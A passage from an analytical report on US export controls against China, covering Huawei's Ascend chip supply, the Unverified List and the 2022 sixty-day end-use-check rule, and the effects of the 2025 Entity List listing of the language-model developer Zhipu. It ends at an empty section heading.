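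Production has grown since then but has not caught up with demand. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, and The Straits Times reports that the company told customers the supply of components was tight. To make up for weaker individual chips, Huawei connects large numbers of them and plans clusters of up to 100,000. It has scheduled the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and 970, for 2027 and 2028.

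The 950 is also the first Ascend family to use memory that Huawei designed itself, though Huawei has not said who manufactures it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume in November 2026. Huawei may have a supplier that outsiders don't know about, or be producing only limited quantities. Either way, memory is a plausible reason for the shortage, alongside SMIC's limited capacity for advanced processors.

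### Did the listings create the industry?

Critics of the American controls often argue that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, writes that Huawei and Cambricon, another listed chip designer, are set to dominate China's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designers to take nearly all of that market.

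The design companies, at least, owe little to the Entity List. Huawei founded HiSilicon in 2004 and announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States listed Huawei. Biren began as a customer of TSMC, and its first large chip was ready before the October 2022 controls. China had already set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and BIS wrote in its December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades.

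The argument is stronger for manufacturing. Before 2020 Huawei had good reason to use TSMC, which was cheaper and years ahead. After losing TSMC, Huawei had to take its most demanding designs to SMIC, which gained a large customer willing to pay for chips that were harder to make and probably more expensive. Chinese toolmakers also gained, as factories looked for equipment that Washington could not block. China would very likely have pursued advanced manufacturing without the footnote, but Huawei, its best chip designer, would have had much less reason to help.

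As in Hygon's case, the country-wide controls increased demand for Chinese AI chips more than the listings did. The Chinese government increased it further in 2025, when it began discouraging companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that the US still allowed.

The listings therefore seem to have moved production to China sooner, while considerably reducing the quality and number of chips. With continued access to TSMC, Huawei could have sold Ascend chips made with a newer process and in much larger numbers. Taiwan also supplied a large part of the silicon for Huawei's AI chips, through the two or three million dies obtained via Sophgo, so the chips were not simply a product of Chinese self-reliance.

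A Chinese AI laboratory placed on the Entity List today can use domestic chips instead, and Zhipu has trained some of its models on them. But The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones more for running the finished models. A listed laboratory must also compete for Huawei's scarce Ascend chips with DeepSeek and other unlisted companies, which can still legally buy some American chips when Huawei has none to sell.

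## The Unverified List and the sixty-day rule of 2022

A private research company discovered TSMC's chips for Huawei by taking apart an AI processor. BIS's own method of finding out where American goods end up is the end-use check, in which a US official visits the buyer. By 2022 China was delaying many of these visits. That October BIS set a deadline, after which a company could be added to the Entity List if a foreign government was still blocking its check. By mid-December BIS had cleared 25 Chinese companies and institutes with Beijing's help. This is the clearest case so far of a threatened listing changing a government's behavior.

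### How a check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes some checks before shipment, to establish that the buyer is genuine, and the rest after the goods have arrived. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure for the others. BIS analysts search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, buyers or destinations. They pass selected cases to an export control officer, who visits the buyer, asks to see the goods and tries to find out whether the buyer is using them as intended. An analyst then recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules,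 "unfavorable" means something is wrong, such as the goods having gone to someone else, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the analyst should add the buyer to an internal watch list or refer the case to investigators.

Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. There were only 12 officers in June that year, or roughly 135 checks each, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In testimony to Congress, the head of BIS put the number at 25 in July 2026 and asked for money to raise it to 65 (Kessler, 2026).

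Even so, the officers check very few exports. In fiscal 2024 BIS approved 174 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong, about one for every 10,000 exports. This ratio slightly understates coverage, because the exports include many harmless goods and the analysts target the risky ones.

### Beijing's consent

American officials have no legal power to enter a factory in Shenzhen. In most countries they can arrange visits fairly freely, but in China they need the agreement of the Ministry of Commerce.

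The two governments have argued about these checks for decades. In October 2003 Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, warned that without further progress on checks "our ability to license exports to certain Chinese companies will decrease" (Washington File, a US government news service, 2003). The following April the two commerce ministries agreed on procedures for the visits and a way to raise disputes, according to a US summary, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004). By October 2004 Juster said that the visits were going ahead without "any resistance" and had found no diversion (Washington File, 2004).

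The terms still favored China. Elsewhere an officer may check goods up to five years after shipment, but in China the check must take place within 180 days, according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report*, a law firm's summary of a December 2023 congressional report. The arrangement also allowed BIS only one full-time officer in the country, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*, which summarizes the same report.

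### What the Unverified List does

When a check fails, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns little about the buyer. The company may have moved, it may be unable to produce the goods or account for them, or its government may have ignored the request. The bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) acknowledges that there may not be enough information in such cases to justify adding the company to the Entity List. BIS can put it on the Unverified List instead.

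Once a company is on the Unverified List, exporters can no longer use license exceptions to supply it, so some controlled goods need an individual license. Before shipping goods that need no license, the exporter must get a signed statement from the buyer promising to follow US export rules and cooperate with checks. The exporter must also file an electronic record of every physical shipment, which gives BIS more information about what the company is buying.

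BIS put ShanghaiTech University on the Unverified List in October 2022. An American supplier could still sell it an ordinary server once the university had signed the required statement. If the university had been on the Entity List, the same sale would have needed a license, which BIS would probably have refused.

Getting off the Unverified List is also easier than getting off the Entity List. The company has to show that it is genuine, usually by passing a check, and one BIS official can then approve the removal. Removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote of several departments.

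### Sixty days, twice

Before October 2022, a foreign ministry could stall a check indefinitely with little consequence. A BIS policy memorandum of October 7 changed that by setting two 60-day periods, which Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains. For a check that BIS requested on January 9, 2023, the dates would have been as follows.

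| Date | Day | What BIS does if the government is still blocking the check |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | 0 | Requests the check |
| March 10 | 60 | Adds the company to the Unverified List |
| May 9 | 120 | Begins the process for adding the company to the Entity List |

The second step only starts the process, because the End-User Review Committee still has to vote and could decide against a listing. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on October 7, 2022, and ended on December 6.

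On the same day, BIS issued the rule that permits such listings. The law firm Paul Hastings, in *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens*, pointed out that a company listed only for what its government had done would find the listing harder to challenge. The rule is hard on such companies, but it also gave Chinese businesses a strong reason to press their Ministry of Commerce to let the inspectors in.

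### What happened next

BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List on October 7. They included ShanghaiTech, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a subsidiary of the chip-equipment maker Naura, and Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of flash memory. BIS did not say which of the 31 checks the Chinese government had blocked. On the same day it removed nine Chinese companies and institutes that it had verified, so China had been allowing some checks before the new policy.

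The larger change came ten weeks later, on December 15, when BIS announced that it had verified 25 more Chinese parties in cooperation with the Chinese government (*Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022). It also moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List, with a policy of denial, because Russia had continued to prevent checks. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS, said the policy was "yielding results".

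Axelrod had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Inspector General's figures for China and Hong Kong support his claim. Fiscal 2023 began on October 1, 2022, six days before the new policy.

| Fiscal year | Exports (millions) | Post-shipment checks approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.57 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2.07 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2.02 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1.91 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1.79 | 174 |

BIS approved these checks, but officers may have tried and failed to complete some of them. China's strict Covid travel controls probably held down the numbers until the end of 2022. But Beijing dropped most of those controls only about a week before BIS announced the 25 removals, and BIS must have done many of the checks by then. The end of the restrictions therefore can't easily explain the first results, though it can explain some of the rise in 2023.

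The cooperation continued, and in August 2023 BIS removed another 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List, according to the agency's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). The announcement came six days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo arrived in China, and China Daily's *27 Chinese entities off US list, biz to grow* noted the timing. Diplomacy may well have influenced when BIS announced the removals, but it still had to complete the checks first.

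After that, Chinese names went on and off the list in smaller numbers. In December 2023 BIS added 13 and removed four, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023). Two other revisions, described by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List* and *Exports Restricted to Eight Entities Added to Unverified List*, together added eleven and removed seven. In April 2025, in what seems to be the latest revision, BIS added five more and removed three, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025). PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List* explains that one of the three removed, Small Leopard Electronics, came off only because BIS had put it on the Entity List the previous October.

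New additions don't necessarily mean that Beijing had gone back to blocking checks, because BIS also adds companies that its officers can't find.

More recently the delays have been on the American side. The Inspector General found 99 of the 642 checks from fiscal 2020 to 2024 still open in BIS's records. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, on goods worth about $1.75 million. The auditors blamed poor supervision at BIS, whose software could not alert managers to overdue cases. Analysts had not closed the other 76 on time. Internal guidance gave them ten days to submit a favorable result and five to submit an unfavorable one, but half of these cases had been open for more than a year. In 13 of them, BIS had not put companies with unfavorable results on its watch list until the auditors raised the issue. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement in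 China was inadequate, saying that checks are only one part of that work.

### Yangtze Memory

The sixty-day rule did not put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List, although the timing makes it look that way. The company joined the Unverified List on October 7, its second sixty-day period ended on December 6, and BIS added it to the Entity List on December 16.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a different reason for listing Yangtze Memory, saying the company might divert goods to companies on the Entity List, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. BIS wrote in the rule that the listing was for "reasons not related to the prevention of an end-use check". It used the same words about Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a maker of chip-making machines that moved from the Unverified List to the Entity List on the same day, and cited that company's purchases of American goods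 in support of China's military modernization.

The reason BIS gives for listing a company affects what the company can do about it. If BIS had listed Yangtze Memory because Beijing refused a visit, allowing the visit would have removed the reason for the listing. A company that BIS suspects of passing goods to Huawei has to show that it won't do so in the future, and one successful inspection would do little to prove that.

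Twenty-five other Chinese companies got off the Unverified List by passing a check, but passing did not protect a company from being listed on other grounds. The same December rule put Cambricon, an AI-chip designer, and a number of research institutes on the Entity List. China still allowed checks in 2023, which suggests that its cooperation did not depend on good overall relations with the United States.

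### Why China complied

BIS had asked the ministry only to schedule visits. Neither the ministry nor the companies had to give up any technology or stop any work. The United States had demanded far more of India and Pakistan in 1998, when it wanted them to limit their nuclear weapons programs.

The threat was also conditional. In its October announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) quoted Axelrod as saying that BIS would list companies if a government prevented timely checks. The memorandum defined what counted as timely, so China knew exactly how to avoid the penalty. BIS had given Huawei and Sugon no such chance to avoid being listed.

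The deadline probably helped, because delay now had consequences, but it may not have been essential. Juster's warning in 2003 had no deadline, and China still agreed to new procedures within six months.

It also mattered that BIS reversed the penalty when a company passed its check, as the removals of December 2022 showed early on. Those companies came off the Unverified List, which a single official could amend. Getting off the Entity List would have been much harder, so companies had good reason to cooperate before the second deadline.

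Russia faced the same terms and did not comply. The United States had already cut off much of its trade with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, so the nine Russian parties had little American trade left to lose. Chinese companies were still buying American goods on a large scale, and most of them would have lost a lot if they had been added to the Entity List.

BIS regained its visits, but Beijing kept its veto and the 180-day limit stayed in place. The congressional report of December 2023 still called for a new agreement because the existing one did not allow "meaningful" checks.

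### What an inspector could learn about AI

In 2000, the US Commerce Department announced its hundredth inspection in China and said that most had been of high-performance computers. Inspections also suit AI chips fairly well, because the chips are expensive and carry serial numbers, and a large cluster needs a building with a heavy power supply. An officer could count the chips in the racks and check them against the exporter's invoice.

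Officers may soon have more chips to count in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now considers sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, and each sale it approves would give officers a known number of chips at a known address.

A count only confirms where the chips are on the day of the visit, though. AI chips stay useful for years, and after 180 days a Chinese buyer could move them without expecting another check. Because a check requires consent, the buyer also knows about it in advance. Even outside China, one inspection may not resolve suspicions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after a 2025 inspection of Megaspeed, the Justice Department was still investigating suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggled chips are even harder to check because no accurate shipping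 record leads an officer to them.

Putting a laboratory on the Entity List also removes most occasions for inspecting it. A post-shipment check follows a recorded shipment, and from April to December 2025 BIS granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the list, for unusual cases such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. If a laboratory buys nothing American and trains its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, an officer checking American exports would have no reason to visit. A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, so BIS can still ask to inspect them.

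Training runs are a much harder subject. From the number of chips, an inspector could work out roughly how much computing a site is capable of. Suppose that it has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and that training uses 40 percent of the peak. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

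That is a useful limit on the size of any model trained there, provided the laboratory has no other site. It doesn't show whether the laboratory spent the three months training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering customers' questions. The racks look much the same in each case, so an inspector would need the operating logs, the software and engineers willing to explain them. The inspector would also have to trust that nobody had edited the logs or paused the run for the visit. The laboratory can copy the finished model's files to another building in a few hours.

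With remote access, the chips and their user can be in different places. An officer could confirm that every chip listed on the invoice is in a Malaysian data center and rate the site favorably while a laboratory in Beijing uses the chips over the network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule therefore requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them. These businesses have contracts and payment records that a visiting inspector would not see, but they have a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

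The sixty-day rule worked partly because BIS could easily tell whether China had met the condition, which was to let the officer in. A conditional threat against an AI project would need a test nearly as clear. A site visit could verify compliance with a demand about the number or location of chips much more easily than with a demand to stop training a particular model.

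## Zhipu and the first listings of language-model developers, 2025 to 2026

In 2022 BIS told China that a company could stay off the Entity List if China let inspectors in. BIS set no such condition when it listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, in January 2025. Zhipu did not learn which work to stop or how large a model it could train without being listed.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. It now goes by Z.ai outside China, and its formal English name is Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its GLM models write text and code, and many are free to download. Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*, put the downloads at more than 30 million by the time of the listing. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, Zhipu was China's largest independent developer of general-purpose models by 2024 revenue.

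### The entry and the reply

In its rule of January 16, 2025, BIS listed the parent company and nine related companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, whereas SenseTime's entry covered only one subsidiary. BIS said the ten advanced China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no military customer, contract or weapon. BIS could use the same wording to list almost any leading Chinese AI laboratory, since the armed forces can use most general advances in AI.

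Each entry covers all items subject to the EAR, and license applications face a presumption of denial. None of the entries has a footnote, but the chip designer Sophgo received footnote 4 on the same day. That footnote would have further limited Zhipu's access to foreign-made chips, though the effect would probably have been small, because Zhipu doesn't design its own chips and the country-wide controls already cover powerful AI chips made abroad.

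Zhipu said that it "strongly opposes" the decision and called it baseless (Cash, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*). It added that it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business, though a company looking for customers and investors would say this whether or not it was true.

Eight months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu had become the first Chinese company to publicly sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. AI developers who sign these voluntary commitments promise to assess and manage severe risks. BIS's reasons for the listing did not concern the safety of Zhipu's models.

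### What Zhipu lost

Zhipu already needed a license for Nvidia's best chips because it was in China. The listing mattered more for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the country-wide controls. For about three months after the listing, Zhipu's unlisted Chinese rivals could buy the H20 without a license, but Zhipu could not. In April 2025, Washington began to require a license for them too.

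Those months were valuable because DeepSeek's success that January had set off a rush for computing power in China. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that the April requirement left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for H20 inventory, which gives a rough idea of how many chips Chinese customers had been expected to buy.

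Zhipu also lost access to ordinary American servers, networking equipment and non-public software. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* reports that the listing limited its access to certain American technologies and suppliers. Any effect of those losses on Zhipu's models is much harder to trace.

Zhipu's capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, its first year on the Entity List, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Research spending rose 45 percent over the same period, to 3.2 billion yuan. Zhipu may have been unable to buy American servers, or it may have preferred to rent servers.

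In its December 2025 prospectus for a share sale in Hong Kong, Zhipu warned investors that it relied heavily on computing infrastructure owned by others. Even in 2024, its capital expenditure was only about a fifth of its research spending. This reliance made Zhipu's placement on the Entity List less effective, because renting computing power involves no shipment to the company.

In the business review that opens its 2025 results, Zhipu reports that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026. It attributes the shortage to the popularity of OpenClaw, a program that uses language models to carry out long tasks. The review does not mention the Entity List.

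### The Beijing Academy

On March 25, 2025, BIS added 80 more entities, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute set up in 2018 with support from the city and national governments. The academy had close links with Zhipu. Tang Jie, one of Zhipu's founders, had led the academy's work on Wu Dao, a very large language model that it announced in 2021.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the academy in a group of 12 organizations from China and Taiwan, most of which made servers. In *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), BIS accused the 12 of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military-industrial complex. Unlike the January rule, the announcement mentioned customers, but it did not name them.

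The academy said it was shocked that BIS had listed a nonprofit research body. It called the decision groundless and demanded its withdrawal.

The academy has continued to publish, and in October 2025 it released Emu3.5, a model that handles both text and images. The academy gives away much of its work, has no sales to track and doesn't compete directly with the commercial laboratories, so its case adds little to the evidence from Zhipu.

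### Models before and after the listing

A language model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, a word or piece of a word. The table gives those "active" parameters in brackets where Zhipu has disclosed them.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | 130 billion | Trained on 768 Nvidia A100s |
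| *January 2025* | *BIS lists Zhipu* | | |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion (32 billion) | |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | 355 billion (32 billion) | Can run on Cambricon and Moore Threads chips |
| January 2026 | GLM-Image, for pictures | 16 billion | Trained on Huawei Ascend chips |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Adapted to run on Chinese chips |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Same as GLM-5.2 | |
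| By August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Built on a model of 750 billion | |

Zhipu has been more open about the chips that run its language models than about those that train them. It trained GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, but that model is far smaller than GLM-5.

Thirteen months after the listing, Zhipu was close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on models from many developers, gave Zhipu's GLM-5 a score of 50 in February 2026. The best American model on its index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 53, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the strongest rival from an unlisted Chinese laboratory, scored 47. GLM-4.7, which Zhipu had released two months earlier, scored 42. At that rate, closing the three-point gap with Claude Opus 4.6 would take a few weeks or months.

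In June 2026, *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Zhipu was also narrowing the gap with American companies in models for cybersecurity.

The amount of computing behind GLM-5 helps explain how a listed company could train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token of text. Zhipu used 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5's main training run, so the run needed roughly

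6 × 40 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 28.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

A site with 10,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could finish the training run in about 20 days. Chips a third as fast would take two months. These estimates leave out failed runs, experiments and the later stages of training, which can multiply the total. Still, a well-funded company could get this much computing power without buying any American chips directly.

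Computing power seems to have limited the size of Zhipu's models. On an earnings call in August 2026, the company answered critics who thought it was only improving existing models and holding back on size. *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (吕, 2026) reports Tang's reply that, with limited computing, blindly adding parameters brought limited returns. GLM-5.3 therefore kept the same design and size as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu spent a month training it further on long tasks with reinforcement learning.

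Tang did not attribute the limit to the listing. A Chinese company that is not on the Entity List also faces country-wide controls and a shortage of domestic chips, and might have made the same choice.

### Revenue, losses and new money

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025, then rose nearly fivefold in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half* converts the half-year figure to $142 million.

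| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Adjusted loss (million yuan) | Research spending (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 312 | 2,958 | 2,466 | 2,195 |
| 2025 | 724 | 4,718 | 3,182 | 3,180 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,072 | 1,964 | 2,131 |

In 2024 Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, but in the first half of 2026, 86.5 percent came from customers who paid to use its models over the internet, many of them for writing code. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that average prices for this service roughly doubled in the first eight months of 2026 while usage rose more than 40-fold.

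Management put annualized revenue at $1.6 billion in August. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) explains that this is August's revenue multiplied by twelve, which implies about 900 million yuan for the month, almost as much as in the whole first half. One exceptional month does not reliably predict a full year's revenue, but customers were clearly not avoiding the company.

Zhipu still loses a lot of money, mainly because its research spending is more than twice its revenue. Its gross margin fell from 50 percent in the first half of 2025 to 26 percent a year later, as it moved from installing models to running them for customers, which requires far more computing. MiniMax, a competitor that is not on the Entity List, also lost large sums, so Zhipu's losses are weak evidence of the list's effect.

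Zhipu continued to attract investors after it was added to the Entity List. In 2024 it had raised 3 billion yuan at a valuation of more than 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion). In March 2025, about two months after it was added, investment funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested roughly 1.8 billion yuan more. The company went public in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, raising $552 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion, according to a commentary on Stockopedia.

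Zhipu did not offer those shares to American investors. The Entity List did not require this, but a separate Treasury rule has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies since January 2, 2025.

Zhipu was able to raise plenty of money from investors elsewhere. In July 2026 it sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion, seven times what it had raised in January. Lee's *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* describes its plan to also raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. At the end of August its shares traded at HK$1,195, ten times the January price, even after falling about 60 percent from their peak in June.

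### A gigawatt of Chinese chips

Zhipu has spent some of its new money on computing. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported in August that the company had switched on more than 50,000 additional Chinese AI chips for inference, the work of running finished models for customers. Zhipu later told the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that it was using on the order of 100,000 Chinese chips for inference.

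In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Zhipu had finished building its own one-gigawatt data center, equipped only with Chinese chips, and had begun to operate part of it. iFeng's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg report, adds that Zhipu had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. In *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, James (2026) ranks the site among the largest that any Chinese model developer has built.

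The gigawatt figure is the site's power capacity, and most of it may still be unused. Huawei's large Ascend systems draw about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including networking. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about 75 megawatts, less than a tenth of the site's capacity. Using the full gigawatt would take more than 600,000 chips, and Huawei already cannot meet demand for its chips.

On the August call, Zhipu said it combined its own clusters with rented computing and purchased services, and used them for every stage from initial training to inference. It did not say how many of the rented chips were American.

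The listing probably encouraged this move to Chinese chips, because Zhipu could not count on getting American ones even if Washington relaxed the country-wide controls. But DeepSeek, which is not on the list, is also planning a huge data center with Huawei chips, so a company could make the same decision without being listed.

### The unlisted laboratories

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba also develop large language models in China, and none was on the Entity List during these months, although a US panel had approved adding DeepSeek. If being on the Entity List seriously harmed Zhipu, it should have fallen behind them.

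DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, four days after BIS listed Zhipu, which was too soon for the listing to have contributed to R1's success. DeepSeek had trained R1 and the underlying V3 model on Nvidia's H800 chips. Zhipu had been free to buy the same chips when Nvidia sold them, so any lead DeepSeek had in January 2025 must have had other causes.

Moonshot is the closest comparison to Zhipu because both are young companies that release their models openly and compete for programmers. Moonshot was behind Zhipu on Artificial Analysis's index in February 2026, but that July it released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Bloomberg story. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 the following month. The lead seems to have changed hands, which is hard to explain if being listed put Zhipu at a large and steady disadvantage.

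Zhipu may nevertheless have had less access to overseas chips than the developer of Kimi K3. The Information reported that Nvidia chips in other countries had been decisive for developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Zhipu could also rent chips abroad, but an overseas data center that depends on American suppliers may be reluctant to take a listed customer. If data centers often turned Zhipu away for this reason, the listing would have deprived it of computing power that it could still legally rent.

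Moonshot also ran short of computing capacity. Two days after releasing Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers in order to serve existing ones. Zhipu had a similar shortage and restricted sales of its programming subscription until the end of July.

MiniMax is the easiest company to compare with Zhipu financially because it went public in Hong Kong a day later. MiniMax's revenue rose 159 percent in 2025 to about $79 million, while Zhipu's rose 132 percent to roughly $100 million. The Stockopedia commentary describes both companies as unusually early to go public, and links this to their heavy spending and to the effect of US-China tensions on venture capital. MiniMax faced those tensions even though it was not on the Entity List.

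Alibaba is much harder to compare, because it is a large cloud-computing company that can fund AI research with profits from its other businesses. It too has reportedly used American chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

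### Why this is a weak test

One listed company is too few for a reliable comparison. If the listing had no effect and chance alone determined the order of the five laboratories, Zhipu would still come last one time in five. It could also finish near the top despite a real handicap if its researchers or managers were better than its rivals'.

Zhipu was also a prominent company when BIS chose to list it, with close links to a leading university and good access to state funding. Those advantages might have allowed it to grow faster than its rivals without the listing, so the listing could have slowed Zhipu even if it performed as well as they did.

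The Chinese government may also have offset some of the damage. City funds' investments in March 2025 came so soon after the listing that they may have been partly a response to it, although Chinese cities were competing to invest in AI companies anyway. Jin and colleagues also describe a national policy of supporting open AI models, which helped both listed and unlisted developers.

All five laboratories also faced the country-wide controls, so comparing them can only detect harm beyond what they shared. Jin and colleagues studied the shared effects by counting how often developers copied public software projects related to language models in order to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers, compared with 0.012 among American ones. These results are consistent with American restrictions pushing Chinese developers toward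 open models, but other things were happening at the same times, and the study does not isolate the effect of listing one company.

Open publication also lets a laboratory on the Entity List benefit from the work of those that are not. In GLM-5, Zhipu used methods that DeepSeek had published for reducing the memory and computing a model needs. If the Entity List restrictions slowed Zhipu's own research, using DeepSeek's methods would hide some of the delay. Because the two companies' results are not independent, comparing them cannot cleanly isolate the effect of the restrictions.

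Renting computing power further reduces the difference between listed and unlisted laboratories. Until November 2026 both could use American chips in overseas data centers, so the listing did not block the route to chips that seems to have mattered most for Moonshot. Zhipu could also rent chips inside China from companies that had bought them legally.

Finally, 22 months is short compared with the several years that chips and servers remain useful, so Zhipu could keep using whatever it had acquired before January 2025. The loss of new American equipment would matter more as the old equipment aged.

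### The delays of November 2026

On November 26, 2026, Reuters reported serious trouble at Zhipu and Moonshot, citing people familiar with the companies. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. GLM-5.5 would have about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as GLM-5.

One person attributed the delay partly to better defenses against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation saves money because a developer can collect worked answers from a rival's model instead of paying experts to write them or using its own computers to find them. OpenAI and Anthropic have made those answers harder to collect, so if Zhipu had planned to train GLM-5.5 on them, it would have to produce more of its own training data.

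The same person said that Zhipu still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. The new U.S. remote-access rule for overseas data centers, in force since November 19, could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

On November 23 Zhipu released GLM-5.4 instead. Zhipu says a new design allows this 750-billion-parameter model to match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If the company's assessment of its own product is right, the delay to GLM-5.5 may set Zhipu back less than the difference in size suggests.

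Moonshot had been releasing a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. To avoid this, the company is looking for more computing to rent in Europe and intends to contact Chinese chip companies, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

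American safeguards against distillation have also slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company, who said it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning behind its models' answers.

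These accounts come from a few unnamed people, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. Developers often miss release dates for ordinary technical reasons, and insiders may prefer to blame Washington. The explanation for GLM-5.5 is also partial. Still, the causes these people gave are specific and fit what is known about how the two companies work.

None of them mentioned the Entity List. OpenAI and Anthropic can block users whether or not BIS has listed them, and the remote-access rule applies to companies headquartered in China, listed or not. Moonshot is unlisted but appears more exposed to the rule than Zhipu, because it trains its models on computing rented abroad, while Zhipu has a data center with Chinese chips.

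### How much the listing added

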